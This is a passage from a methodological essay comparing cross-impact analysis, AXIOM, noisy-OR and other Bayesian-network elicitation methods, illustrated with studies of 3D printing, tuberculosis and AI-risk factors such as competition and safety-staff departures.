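The match is exact because no factor in this network has more than one parent. When a factor has several parents, many tables can fit the same multipliers equally well. Roponen and Salo start their solver with equal values for all conditional probabilities, and it converges to a distribution close to uniform. They consider this appropriate where the experts have said nothing about dependence. They also describe a second optimisation that searches the other distributions with the same pairwise probabilities, for example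 to find the one that makes a particular scenario most probable or gives the worst expected outcome. This second optimisation is worth running before relying on the fitted network, because it shows how far a result depends on the solver's starting point.

### 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces

Roponen and Salo applied their method to the use of 3D printing by the Finnish Defence Forces in 2035. After a literature review and interviews, they held a four-hour online workshop with experts from the military and the research community. The group settled on eleven factors, ranging from the growth of the global industry to the importance of printed spare parts in a crisis. Each factor has three outcomes, which gives 177,147 scenarios.

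The experts agreed on marginal probabilities and then scored the influence of one outcome on another from −3 to 3. The analysts converted the seven scores into multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1½, 2 and 3, and the experts knew the conversion while they worked. Their answers contained contradictions. One row of scores implied that stable growth of the global industry would make some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely. This is impossible because the three cost levels cover every possibility, so their probabilities must sum to 1.

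A laptop computed the distribution in 3.9 seconds. The authors' machines could not have fitted all the scenarios at once, because they ran out of memory at tens of thousands of scenarios. Computing time depends mainly on how many parents each factor has. In a separate test with random inputs, a network of 121 factors with no more than three parents each took 0.36 seconds.

In the fitted distribution, there is a 41% probability that printed spare parts will have little importance in either peacetime or a crisis. The most probable combination of the seven factors outside the Defence Forces has a probability of 8.62%. Given that combination, printed parts are very likely to matter in a crisis but unlikely to matter in peacetime. Roponen and Salo conclude that the Defence Forces should train and prepare in peacetime for crisis use, because the capability is unlikely to develop by itself. In a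 more pessimistic combination, with a probability of 2.28%, printed spare parts are unlikely to play any role.

Results that depend on many factors at once deserve caution. Two of the eleven factors, one of them the importance of printed parts in a crisis, have six parents each. The table for such a factor covers 3⁶ = 729 combinations of its parents' outcomes. Each combination needs two probabilities, since the third follows from the requirement that they sum to 1, so the table has 1,458 free numbers. The experts' judgments supply at most 26 independent constraints on these numbers, two from the factor's own marginal probabilities and four from its relation to each parent, and the solver determines whatever the constraints leave open.

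Judging one factor irrelevant to another can also shape a result before any calculation. *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method* (Laurila, 2023) applies the same procedure to civilian and military drones in Finland in 2040, using seven factors and 2,187 scenarios. In the resulting Bayesian network, the civilian and military factors are almost independent of each other. Laurila attributes this to the small number of arrows between the two groups, which are connected only through the drones' carrying capacity. The experts had largely created that separation when they decided which blocks of the matrix to leave empty.

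### How close the fitted distribution comes to the true one

In an appendix, Roponen and Salo tested whether the order of the factors affects the result. They generated ten random distributions over eight factors with three outcomes each, and calculated the marginal probabilities and multipliers from them. They then fitted each distribution in five random orders and summed the absolute differences between the fitted probabilities of all 6,561 scenarios. This sum is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no scenario in common. It ranged from 0.0130 to 0.0273 between orders, and from 0.0211 to 0.0304 when they compared these results with fitting all the scenarios at once.

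The order of the factors therefore made little difference, but these inputs were perfectly consistent because each set came from an actual distribution. Experts' answers are seldom perfectly consistent, and when they conflict, the solver fits the early factors to one another first and then fits the later factors to those. The test does not measure how much the order matters in that case.

The fitted distributions were much further from the random ones that had supplied the inputs. Roponen and Salo say only that they "differed significantly", because the fit kept the marginal probabilities and multipliers but lost all information about dependence among three or more factors. By a rough calculation, the distance from the random distributions would be about 25 times the largest difference between orders. Random probabilities of the kind they used differ from a uniform distribution by about 0.74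 on the same measure, and the fit can remove little of that difference because it has to match only 128 independent quantities out of 6,560 and otherwise stays close to uniform.

The test used random distributions as a worst case, and real dependencies are probably more regular. Even so, every fitted distribution in the test reproduced all of its multipliers exactly, so a perfect fit to the experts' answers is not evidence that the scenario probabilities are right.

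### Multiplying odds instead of probabilities

A multiplier can push a probability above 1. If an outcome has a probability of 0.4 and an expert gives it the highest score, the new probability is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. In the 3D-printing study, the experts gave a probability of 0.9 that Finnish law would treat 3D printing like other manufacturing. Even the lowest positive score would raise this to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35.

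Multiplying the odds avoids the problem. The odds of an outcome are P/(1 − P), so a probability of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3. Three times those odds is 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. The result stays below 1 however large the multiplier is. Haapasalo (2025), in *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, a student presentation at Aalto University, redefines the multiplier in this way:

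P(A|B) = M × P(A) / (1 − P(A) + M × P(A)).

However, the new multiplier is no longer the same in both directions. News of an incident raises the probability of intense competition from 0.5 to 0.8, which multiplies its odds by 4. Intense competition raises the probability of an incident from 0.25 to 0.4, which multiplies its odds by only 2. The ordinary multiplier is 1.6 either way. An analyst who uses odds must therefore tell the experts which event's odds they are changing. (Statisticians use a different odds ratio, which compares the odds of A when B occurs with the odds when it does not. That one is symmetric, and it is 6 for competition and an incident.)

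Using odds does not remove the other contradictions either. The formula accepts the expert's answers about the licensing law, which multiply the odds of postponement by 4, but those answers are still incoherent.

Haapasalo compared the two versions over 100 optimisation runs. They gave similar distributions for the most probable scenarios, which together made up 10% of the total probability, and significantly different ones for the rest. Haapasalo saw no practical advantage in the new version and considered both viable. This is weak evidence, and comparing the two versions with each other cannot show which is more accurate. It suggests that the meaning of the scale can affect most of the distribution even when the results for the most probable scenarios are similar.

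### AXIOM

Panula-Ontto described AXIOM, the Advanced Cross-Impact Option Method, in his master's thesis and developed it further in his doctoral dissertation. Like the early cross-impact methods, it relies on simulation. An AXIOM model represents factors as statements, each with two or more possible outcomes called options. Every option has an initial probability, and every statement has a timestep, a number that determines when the simulation selects its outcome. An impact specifies how an option of one statement changes the probability of an option of another.

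The expert does not give the new probability directly, but chooses an updating function from a list with labels such as +1 or +3. Panula-Ontto adapted this idea from BASICS, an older cross-impact method with six fixed functions. In his standard set, a number m between −1 and 1 expresses the strength of the impact, and an option with current probability p receives the new probability

p(1 + m)² / (4mp + (1 − m)²).

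This formula multiplies the option's odds by ((1 + m)/(1 − m))². The function labelled +3 has m = 0.375 and multiplies the odds by 4.84, so it raises a probability of 0.4 to about 0.76 and a probability of 0.9 to about 0.98. The probabilities of the statement's other options shrink in proportion, which keeps the total at 1. Modellers can also define functions of other shapes, such as one that never raises a probability above 0.85.

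The simulation processes the statements in order of their timesteps, and in random order where the timesteps are equal. For each statement, it draws one option according to the current probabilities. The impacts of that option then change the probabilities of statements that are still undecided. When every statement has an outcome, the program records the scenario, restores the initial probabilities and starts again. After many runs, the share of runs in which an option occurred estimates its probability. To estimate a conditional probability, the analyst counts only the runs in which the condition occurred.

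The estimated probability of an option can differ from the initial probability the expert gave. Suppose that intense competition has a probability of 0.5, that an incident has an initial probability of 0.25, and that intense competition doubles the odds of an incident. The probability of an incident is then 0.4 in runs with intense competition and still 0.25 in the others. Over all runs, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. To bring it back to 0.25, the analyst would have to add a second impact that divides the odds by three when competition is not intense.

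Panula-Ontto thinks such differences mainly reveal inconsistent initial probabilities or causes missing from the model. In this example, however, the 0.25 may be a good marginal probability, and the difference arises because nobody asked the expert how likely an incident is without intense competition. Roponen and Salo avoid this by holding the marginal probabilities fixed.

Standard algorithms can also learn a Bayesian network from the recorded scenarios. Panula-Ontto sees this as a way to combine expert opinion with statistical models. But the network also reflects the simulation's sampling errors. In 100,000 runs, a scenario with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing. Roponen and Salo criticise simulation methods because they can miss improbable scenarios, which can have very serious consequences.

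### Does AXIOM suit experts better than probability tables?

Panula-Ontto argues that experts can consider two factors at a time but struggle with long lists of combinations, and that their estimates are approximate anyway. A group that has to supply too many numbers also has little time left to discuss them, and discussion is the main check on a model built from opinion.

He supports the claim by counting the inputs for three abstract models. In the most sparsely connected model, a Bayesian network needs 102 numbers and a cross-impact model needs 120. In the second, which has more connections, the network needs 216 and the cross-impact model 174. In the third, where the factors have more outcomes, the network needs 1,585 and the cross-impact model 457. Whether the cross-impact model needs fewer numbers therefore depends on having many connections or many outcomes. However, he expects experts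 to fill in no more than half of the cross-impact cells in practice.

AXIOM requires fewer answers from experts, but those answers are still imprecise. An expert who chooses +3 cannot know what the probability will be when the impact takes effect, because other impacts may already have changed it. Panula-Ontto accepts this imprecision in exchange for easier questions. *The AXIOM approach for probabilistic and causal modeling with expert elicited inputs* recommends the method for systems that lack statistical data, where it is also hardest to check whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. A more direct test would be to have comparable groups of experts model the same well-documented system in both ways and compare the results.

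Impacts judged one cause at a time can also give very inaccurate probabilities when causes act together. In Panula-Ontto's example, an effect has a probability of 0.01 without any of its three causes, 0.05 with one, 0.125 with two and 0.99 with all three. If three equal impacts are set to give the correct 0.125 for two causes, they give about 0.04 for one and only 0.35 for all three. He proposes adding a fourth impact that applies only when all three causes occur, though the software available when he wrote did not yet support this. Experts would then have to judge combinations of causes, as they do for a conditional probability table, but only the combinations they believe matter.

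### The same judgments in each method

The earlier network with two independent safeguards provides a simple comparison. An incident has a probability of 0.9 if both safeguards fail and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability is 0.3, rising to 0.5 if a particular safeguard is known to have failed. An analyst who knows only the figures for single factors and pairs would obtain the following probabilities of an incident.

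| Safeguards that fail | Original network | All values that fit the judgments | AXIOM with single-cause impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.81 |
| One only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.01 |

The method of Salo and colleagues would report the ranges. Roponen and Salo's method would report a single value from each range, but every table that satisfies the judgments has a squared error of zero, so the experts' answers don't determine which table the solver returns. The AXIOM column assumes that the analyst adjusts the standard impacts until the simulation reproduces the pairwise figures. It matches the maximum-entropy solution because both assume that each failure multiplies the odds of an incident by the same amount whether or not the other safeguard has failed. Experts who were asked only about pairs have not said that this assumption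 holds, and it is false in the original network.

The pairwise judgments therefore allow any probability of an incident from 0 to 0.2 when both safeguards work. Asking the experts one more question would fix this, because any one of the three probabilities in the table determines the other two. If they put the probability of an incident with both safeguards working at 0.1, the pairwise figures imply 0.1 when one fails and 0.9 when both fail. Roponen and Salo note that an analyst could easily add individual judgments about three or more factors to their optimisation as extra constraints. They did not collect any in their study, because the number of possible questions grows too quickly for experts to answer them all.

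## How many judgments each method needs and how well people make them

A cross-impact matrix for ten yes-or-no factors requires 100 judgments, or 55 if the experts give multipliers instead of conditional probabilities.

The number of judgments in a Bayesian network depends on its graph. A yes-or-no factor with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of its parents' outcomes. If there are ten factors and none has more than two parents, the first factor in the order needs one probability, the second at most two, and each of the other eight at most four, for a total of at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35.

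| Most parents any factor has | Most numbers a ten-factor network needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 111 |
| 9 | 1,023 |

The network takes less work than the matrix only if its graph is sparse. With up to three parents per factor, the network needs fewer numbers than a matrix of conditional probabilities, though it can need more than a matrix of multipliers. A single factor with nine parents needs 512 numbers, five times as many as the whole matrix.

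AI risk factors may not form a sparse graph, because a serious incident could plausibly depend on competition, regulation, staffing, security and several other factors. An analyst can reduce the number of parents by adding intermediate factors. For example, nine causes could be split into three groups of three, which influence "pressure to release early", "weak internal controls" and "weak outside oversight" respectively. Those three intermediate factors would then be the incident's only parents. With yes-or-no factors, the incident and each intermediate factor need a table of 8 numbers, for a total of 32 instead of 512. But this is valid only if each group of causes affects the incident solely through its intermediate factor.

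The experts also have to supply the graph. Ten factors have 90 possible arrows between them, or 45 if the analyst has put the factors in order first. The network then needs 80 answers (45 yes-or-no answers about arrows and 35 probabilities), not far below the matrix's 100. The yes-or-no questions are quicker to answer, but a mistaken "no" removes a direct dependence from the model.

### Filling a long table from a few numbers

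Experts rarely have time to fill in a long conditional probability table line by line. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) compares eleven methods that generate the table from a few answers. In its example, a factor and its three parents have five outcomes each. The full table has 125 lines and 500 free numbers, but with these methods the expert gives only 3 to 60 numbers, depending on the method.

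The best known shortcut for yes-or-no factors is the noisy-OR, which Pearl described in 1988. It assumes that each cause, when present, may produce the effect by itself, independently of the other causes. If qᵢ is the probability that cause i succeeds and q₀ (the "leak") is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect, then

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × Π(1 − qᵢ),

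where the product runs over the causes that are present. The effect is absent only if all of them fail.

Suppose a rushed release causes a serious incident with probability 0.3, a security breach causes one with probability 0.5, and causes outside the model produce one with probability 0.05 (the "leak"). If both the rushed release and the breach occur, a noisy-OR model gives the probability of an incident as 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.67. With nine yes-or-no causes, this method needs ten numbers instead of the 512 in a full conditional probability table.

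The result depends on how the question is worded. In this calculation, 0.3 is the probability that the rushed release causes an incident when every other cause is absent, including those outside the model. An expert might instead give the probability of an incident when the rushed release is the only listed cause present, which already includes the leak. If the answers for both causes included the leak, the correct probability of an incident with both present would be 0.63.

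A cell of a cross-impact matrix holds a different number, the probability of the effect given one cause when other causes may also be present. If each cause is independently present with probability 0.5, P(incident | rushed release) is 0.50, because a security breach may also be present. An analyst who put numbers from a matrix straight into the noisy-OR formula would count the other causes twice.

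Fenton, Neil and Caballero developed the ranked nodes method in 2007 for factors with graded outcomes such as low, medium and high. It places the levels on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert chooses a function to combine the parents' levels, assigns a weight to each parent, and says how precisely the parents determine the result. The method then spreads probability around the combined value using a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1.

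A simplified calculation puts each level at the midpoint of its third of the scale. Suppose competition is high (5/6) and security weakness is low (1/6), and competition has twice the weight. The weighted average is (2 × 5/6 + 1/6)/3 = 0.61. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the probabilities of low, medium and high incident risk are 3%, 62% and 35%. Three numbers (the two weights and the standard deviation) and a choice of function replace the 18 free numbers in the full table.

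Both shortcuts use the same kind of judgment as a cross-impact matrix, with roughly one number for each influence. Unlike a bare matrix, they have an explicit rule for combining influences, as does AXIOM. The choice of rule can matter as much as the experts' numbers. In the noisy-OR example, the probability of an incident is 0.05 with neither cause, 0.335 with only a rushed release and 0.525 with only a security breach. With both causes, the noisy-OR gives 0.67, but multiplying the baseline odds by each cause's odds ratio, as AXIOM's standard functions do, gives 0.91. Multiplying the baseline probability by the ratio by which each cause raises it would give an impossible 3.5.

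### Two capabilities that are harmful only together

Suppose one AI capability is finding unknown software vulnerabilities, another is running long operations without human help, and the probability of serious harm is 0.8 if a model has both and 0.01 otherwise. An expert asked about each capability alone would correctly answer that it adds nothing to the risk, so both values of q are zero. The noisy-OR then gives a probability of 0.01 for the two together, one-eightieth of the true probability.

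An analyst could raise the single-capability numbers until the formula gave 0.8 when both capabilities are present. But if the two numbers were equal, the model would put the probability of harm from either capability alone at 0.56. No choice of numbers gives the right answer in all four cases.

A cross-impact matrix would capture some of the danger. If the two capabilities are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the overall probability of harm is about 0.21, and learning that a model has one of them raises it to about 0.41. The expert's answer reflects the combination because the matrix question includes cases in which the model also has the other capability, but the matrix does not show that the harm requires both.

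The ranked nodes method can represent this kind of dependence if the expert chooses a weighted minimum, which keeps the risk low while either capability is low. A weighted average would give a middling risk when only one capability is strong. The expert can also use different functions for different parts of the table. Laitila and Virtanen propose first asking the expert for the two most probable outcomes in extreme cases, such as one parent at its highest level and the others at their lowest. A program then finds which functions and weights are compatible with the answers, so the analyst can test the combination rule before relying on it.

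With only two capabilities, it is safest to ask for all four rows of the table. The shortcuts save work when there are many causes, but dangerous combinations are also easiest to overlook then. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so someone has to decide which combinations to ask about separately.

### How well people judge conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities are difficult to judge even for two familiar quantities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment that Clemen, Fischer and Winkler published in 2000. Business students with some training in statistics judged how height relates to weight, and how share prices relate to one another and to market indices. The experimenters could compare the answers with data. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy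 and were among the worst for coherence. Direct estimates of joint probabilities were the least accurate. Participants found these two methods harder than the others.

Some of the easier formats resemble cross-impact scores. The experiment included a seven-point verbal scale from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, and Werner and colleagues report good accuracy and coherence in studies with such scales. This gives some support to the scores from −3 to 3 in Roponen and Salo's study of 3D printing. However, a verbal score for height and weight is converted into a correlation that can be checked against data. Roponen and Salo's scores concern the future of 3D printing, and the analysts chose a convention for converting them into multipliers.

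In another format, participants estimated probabilities about two members of a population, such as how likely it is that the taller of two people is also the heavier. Their answers were fairly accurate and seldom incoherent. But few factors in AI risk models have a population to draw on. For example, there's no set of comparable worlds in which an analyst could count how often a licensing law accompanied a delayed release.

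According to Werner and colleagues, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) also found incoherent conditional judgments, and their experts performed much better when given a joint probability table. For two yes-or-no events, this is a square of four cells whose row and column totals are the marginal probabilities. In the earlier example of the licensing law and postponed release, the cell for both events would hold 0.25 although the total for postponement is only 0.20, so the contradiction would be visible. Adding a table for each of the 45 pairs in a ten-factor matrix would therefore take little effort, though it would not reveal contradictions among three or more events.

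The tables in a Bayesian network often require a probability given several conditions. Werner and colleagues report that experts grew more concerned as the list of conditions lengthened. In one experiment, 14 experts in two groups judged how sulphur dioxide emissions relate to fine particles in the air over Alabama. One group gave conditional probabilities and the other gave correlations. The three most accurate experts had judged correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better when the researchers averaged performance by method and model. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because the two groups worked with different versions of the model.

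There is some evidence that the noisy-OR makes these tables easier to fill accurately. In an experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2004), participants learned about an imaginary rock whose anti-gravity depended on three causes. They set the causes in a simulation, observed the results, and then estimated the probabilities in three ways. Noisy-OR questions that allowed for a leak gave the most accurate tables, and direct questions about every combination gave the least accurate. These participants had a simulation to learn from, whereas experts on AI risk have almost no observations of the combinations they are asked about. Noisy-OR's advantage should also shrink or reverse when causes interact, as the two AI capabilities do.

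The evidence for the ranked nodes method is weaker. Laitila and Virtanen cite a study of electronic components by the method's inventors, in which filling in the table by hand was laborious and produced inconsistent probabilities. The ranked nodes method produced a consistent table with much less effort. But a formula will produce a consistent table from almost any inputs, so consistency does not show that the probabilities were more accurate.

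### A network built by tuberculosis experts

*Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues, 2016) reports an Australian trial that tested how much of a small network experts can supply. The trial recruited eight health experts to model tuberculosis among migrants. They first practised on a simple problem about wet grass. Then, working online, they answered alone in a first round and revised their answers after seeing everyone else's.

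The network had eight factors, which allowed 56 possible arrows. The researchers sorted the factors into four stages, from background to future disease, and excluded arrows that pointed back to an earlier stage. This left 34 possible arrows for the experts to judge. Each "yes" counted as +1 and each "no" as −1, and an arrow entered the network if its total reached 3. The experts omitted the arrow from "decision to do a blood test" to "test result". Several had apparently not realised that the result could be "no result", so the researchers added the arrow themselves.

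The resulting tables covered eight factors and had 138 lines. The eight experts judged only 18 of these lines, chosen mainly because they described best and worst cases. The researchers filled most of the remaining lines by interpolation and left the tables for age and region of origin to be set for the population being tested.

Barons, Mascaro and Hanea have since proposed a more systematic way to interpolate, called InterBeta. In the standard form, the expert describes the best and worst cases and weights the parents, and the method fits a family of bell-like curves between the two extremes. Laitila and Virtanen count 11 numbers for their example with three parents, compared with 500 in the full table. An expert who wants to describe the dependence in more detail can weight particular outcomes or combinations separately, but must then answer more questions.

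The tuberculosis experts' answers moved closer together in the second round for every question except one, but they did not necessarily become more accurate. For a young child with untreated latent tuberculosis, the first answers varied widely although the experts generally reported medium or high confidence, and the variation disappeared in the second round. On a handful of occasions, two experts gave answers exactly opposite to what the researchers expected. The researchers treated these as slips and reversed them. Nothing in the network would have flagged such a mistake, as with the swapped figures for departures of safety staff.

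The team also compared the result with a network that one of its members had been building by conventional interviews.

| Outcome | Conventional network | Network from the online trial |
|---|---|---|
| No tuberculosis now | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| Latent tuberculosis now | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| Active tuberculosis now | 0.00004 | 0.0027 |
| Latent tuberculosis in the future | 0.159 | 0.064 |
| Active tuberculosis in the future | 0.0098 | 0.0102 |

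The two networks agree closely on common outcomes, and Nicholson and colleagues consider the agreement exceptionally good in most cases. But the networks' probabilities of current active tuberculosis differ by a factor of almost 70. Their conditional tables for future disease also diverged most where current disease was active, a case so rare that it barely affected the overall figures. The researchers acknowledge that neither network is a standard of accuracy. A model of catastrophic AI risk mainly concerns rare outcomes, so agreement on common ones would provide little reassurance.

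### Experiments with BARD

Some of the same researchers later developed BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), a technique and web-based software for building Bayesian networks in groups. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an aid to analytic reasoning. BARD was part of a programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA planned an independent test of BARD and three competing systems, but so many volunteers dropped out that the test produced no useful data. The available evidence therefore comes from the developers' own experiments.

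The first of these, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020), tested a version of the software for individuals. Twenty-nine participants used the software, and 30 received general training in probability and used a blank document. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three problems. The software group earned 48% of the available marks on average, and the other group earned 32%. On the questions that explicitly asked for probabilities, the scores were 48% and 20%. The software group also received three and a half hours of training, compared with one and a half for the other group, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

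In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the exchange of ideas within groups. They report that even minimal Delphi-style contact improved the graphs people drew. The effect was between 0.5 and 1.3 on Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two group averages by the control group's standard deviation.

Korb and colleagues then tested the complete system with 256 participants over five weeks. They randomly assigned people to 25 teams using BARD or to a control group of 58 individuals using Google's office software. The teams did better on all three problems, with very large effect sizes of between 1.4 and 2.2. But the teams had collaborators, extra training and report templates as well as a network. The experiment compared this whole package with ordinary practice, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the network.

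The problems stated the relevant probabilities, so each had an undisputed correct answer. Participants had to work out how the pieces of evidence were connected and what followed from them. In one problem, two causes could each explain an observation, and confirming one should lower the probability of the other. People find this adjustment difficult, and a correctly built network makes it automatically. Korb and colleagues compare the software to a calculator, which combines the numbers accurately if the user enters them correctly. The experiments are good evidence that networks help people reason from given probabilities, but they did not test whether people can supply accurate ones.

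These results also do not favour networks over matrices, because nobody in the control groups used a cross-impact matrix. A computer can calculate the consequences of a matrix too, once a method such as Roponen and Salo's has fitted a probability distribution to it. Neither the BARD experiments nor the tuberculosis trial compared a group building a matrix with a similar group building a network for the same problem. Such a comparison should give both groups the same amount of time and score their answers about combinations of factors as well as pairs.

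### Language models as the experts

A language model can answer thousands of questions, so using one could make the number of judgments less of a limit, or no limit at all, for either method. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five members of an expert panel on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They prompted the simulated experts to challenge one another before agreeing on each answer. The paper, dated April 2026, had not been peer-reviewed.

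The panel chose 15 factors with three outcomes each and filled in a Cross-Impact Balances matrix. The matrix has 1,890 scores, one for each of the nine combinations of outcomes in each of the 15 × 14 ordered pairs of factors. The panel also gave every score a confidence level from 1 to 5, and most human panels would not have the patience to make this many judgments.

Cross-Impact Balances adds up the scores that each possible outcome receives from the outcomes of the other factors. A scenario is consistent if every factor has the outcome with the highest total, or one tied for highest. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random, by more where the panel had reported less confidence, and simulated 10,000 paths to 2050. The share of paths with a given outcome depends on the model's scores and the confidence it reported, so it is not a forecast probability unless somebody has checked both.

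Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts. Readers can follow the argument behind each score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, but a persuasive argument can accompany a poor score. One model played all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate training and experience. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for the panel members, which would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A more informative check would be to have human specialists score a random sample of the cells without seeing the model's answers.

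The scores also don't show whether the model can give coherent conditional probabilities, because Cross-Impact Balances accepts any set of scores, while conditional probabilities have to satisfy the product rule. An analyst could test a language model by asking for P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(B|A) in separate conversations, so that it cannot calculate the last answer from the other three. Repeating each question would help distinguish a systematic contradiction from random variation in the answers. The analyst could then test groups of three events, as with the three rival AI bills. A model that passed these tests would still need a test against events with known outcomes.

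If a language model can supply many judgments with little effort, there is less reason to ask it only about pairs of factors. A Bayesian network over the same 15 three-outcome factors would need at most 1,862 probabilities if each factor had up to four parents, slightly fewer than the 1,890 scores in the matrix. The language model could estimate probabilities for combinations of causes directly, without a noisy-OR or interpolation. Human experts would then have to check estimates for combinations they find hard to judge.

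## Whether an entry or an arrow states a cause

Analysts usually ask experts how likely one event is, given that another occurs. A government that wants to reduce the risk of a serious AI incident needs to know instead how likely an incident would be if the government changed something.

### Learning of departures and preventing them

In the example of competition (C), safety staff departures (L) and an incident (I), learning that safety staff have left raises the probability of an incident from 0.25 to P(I|L) = 0.34, while learning that they have stayed lowers it to P(I|not L) = (0.25 − 0.17)/0.5 = 0.16.

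Suppose instead that a government pays safety staff so well that none of them leaves. This is an intervention, meaning that somebody imposes the outcome from outside. In Pearl's notation, the probability of an incident is then P(I|do(not L)). If somebody forced the staff out, it would be P(I|do(L)).

Assume for the moment that the network's arrows from C to L and from C to I state causes. The payments then cut the arrow from competition to departures, so the table for L drops out of the calculation. Competition keeps its ordinary probability of 0.5:

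P(I|do(not L)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Forcing the staff out also gives 0.25. News of departures changes the estimate only because it is evidence of intense competition, and forced departures are not evidence of that.

A policymaker who read the matrix causally would expect the payments to cut the probability of an incident from 0.25 to 0.16, but the payments would not change it. And once everyone stays for the money, the absence of departures no longer suggests that competition is mild. The causal reading is correct for competition itself. The matrix implies that P(I|not C) = 0.1, and preventing intense competition would lower the probability of an incident to 0.1. The cells don't show that the causal reading is right for competition and wrong for departures.

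Even if we know that competition is a common cause, the matrix may not be enough to calculate the effect of preventing departures. If departures might also affect incidents directly, we need the probability of an incident for each combination of competition and departures, which the matrix does not contain. Its nine numbers are consistent with any probability of an incident from 0.21 to 0.40 when departures are prevented.

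### What the entries were supposed to mean

According to Roponen and Salo, many early cross-impact methods, including Gordon's and Helmer's, estimated probabilities by considering causal relations. In *Problems in futures research*, Helmer (1977) contrasted a "causal" cross-impact model with "correlational" cross-impact analysis, which had attracted criticism. But the question Gordon asked experts can be read as causal or correlational. He also used a rule for conditional probabilities to calculate how one event's non-occurrence affects another event, and this rule can give the wrong answer for causal probabilities when the two events have a common cause.

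Roponen and Salo count any statistical dependence as a cross-impact, whatever produces it. In their example, a building has a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. Neither alarm sets off the other, but a fire sets off both, so when one is sounding, the other is more likely to be sounding too. The cross-impact multiplier for the pair is therefore above 1. The multiplier is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two events causes the other, or whether either does.

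A matrix of conditional probabilities has different numbers in the two directions, but the difference doesn't show which factor causes the other. P(I|C) is 0.4 and P(C|I) is 0.8 because incidents are rarer than intense competition. However, someone who enters an impact in one direction and zero in the other cannot be reporting conditional probabilities. If learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged, learning A must also leave the probability of B unchanged, since both statements mean that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

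### Turoff's log-odds model

Turoff concluded in 1972 that conditional probabilities do not apply directly to causal judgments, and proposed a different formula. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) includes both his approach and Dalkey's, and its index lists Dalkey's under "Bayesian-based theory" and Turoff's under "non-Bayesian theory".

Turoff's model works with the logarithm of an event's odds. If Pᵢ is the probability of event i, then

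ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)) = Gᵢ + Σₖ CᵢₖPₖ,

where the sum runs over the other events in the model. The number Cᵢₖ measures the influence of event k on event i. It can take any value, and zero means no influence. Gᵢ stands for the influence of everything outside the model.

To find Cᵢₖ, the analyst asks for R, the new probability of i if k were certain to occur. In the formula, Pₖ then rises to 1, so

Cᵢₖ = [ln(R/(1 − R)) − ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ))]/(1 − Pₖ).

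The estimator may instead judge the probability of i if k were certain not to occur. The estimator needs to judge only one of the two probabilities, because the formula gives the other.

In *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Bañuls apply an extended version of the method to software projects. Turoff supplied all the estimates for their model, which has 18 events. Four are source events, initial conditions that nothing else in the model can influence. Ten are dynamic events, which may influence one another, and four are outcomes, which influence nothing. The matrix therefore contains many one-way impacts, which make sense only if they are read as causal.

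Some of Turoff's numbers would fail an ordinary coherence test. He gives a probability of 0.75 that a supplier will adapt an existing software package, and 0.35 that a large study involving users will determine the requirements. The entry for the study's influence on the adaptation is −3.82, which corresponds to a drop from 0.75 to 0.20. But given the first two probabilities, both events must occur together with a probability of at least 0.10, so the probability of the adaptation given the study must be at least 0.29. If it were 0.20, the probability of the adaptation without the study would have to be 1.05 to keep the overall probability at 0.75.

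Turoff's formula makes it 0.92. Because the formula works with odds, it never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. However, the average of 0.20 and 0.92, weighted by the probability of the study, is 0.67, not 0.75. The model uses the estimates without combining them into a joint distribution.

Turoff and Bañuls defend this by analogy with quantum mechanics. They write that probabilities of causal relationships there "do not follow the probability calculus", and their formula has the same shape as the Fermi–Dirac distribution. The resemblance is weak support, since logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses the same curve and follows the probability calculus.

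A better argument supports part of Turoff's position. Bayes' rule, which relates P(A|B) to P(B|A), does not relate P(A|do(B)) to P(B|do(A)), because these describe two different interventions. Causal estimates therefore need not satisfy the product rule across interventions, but they must still obey the rules of probability within each one, including that the probabilities of all the scenarios sum to 1.

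The constants Gᵢ do not reliably show whether a model is missing a cause. Turoff and Bañuls attribute only 9% of the total influence in their software model to events outside it. But each event has its own constant, so the constants cannot represent an outside event that affects two listed events at once. If a model omitted competition, an expert with correct causal beliefs would enter zero between departures and incidents, and the two constants would not show that these events tend to occur together.

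### Whether causal answers explain incoherent matrices

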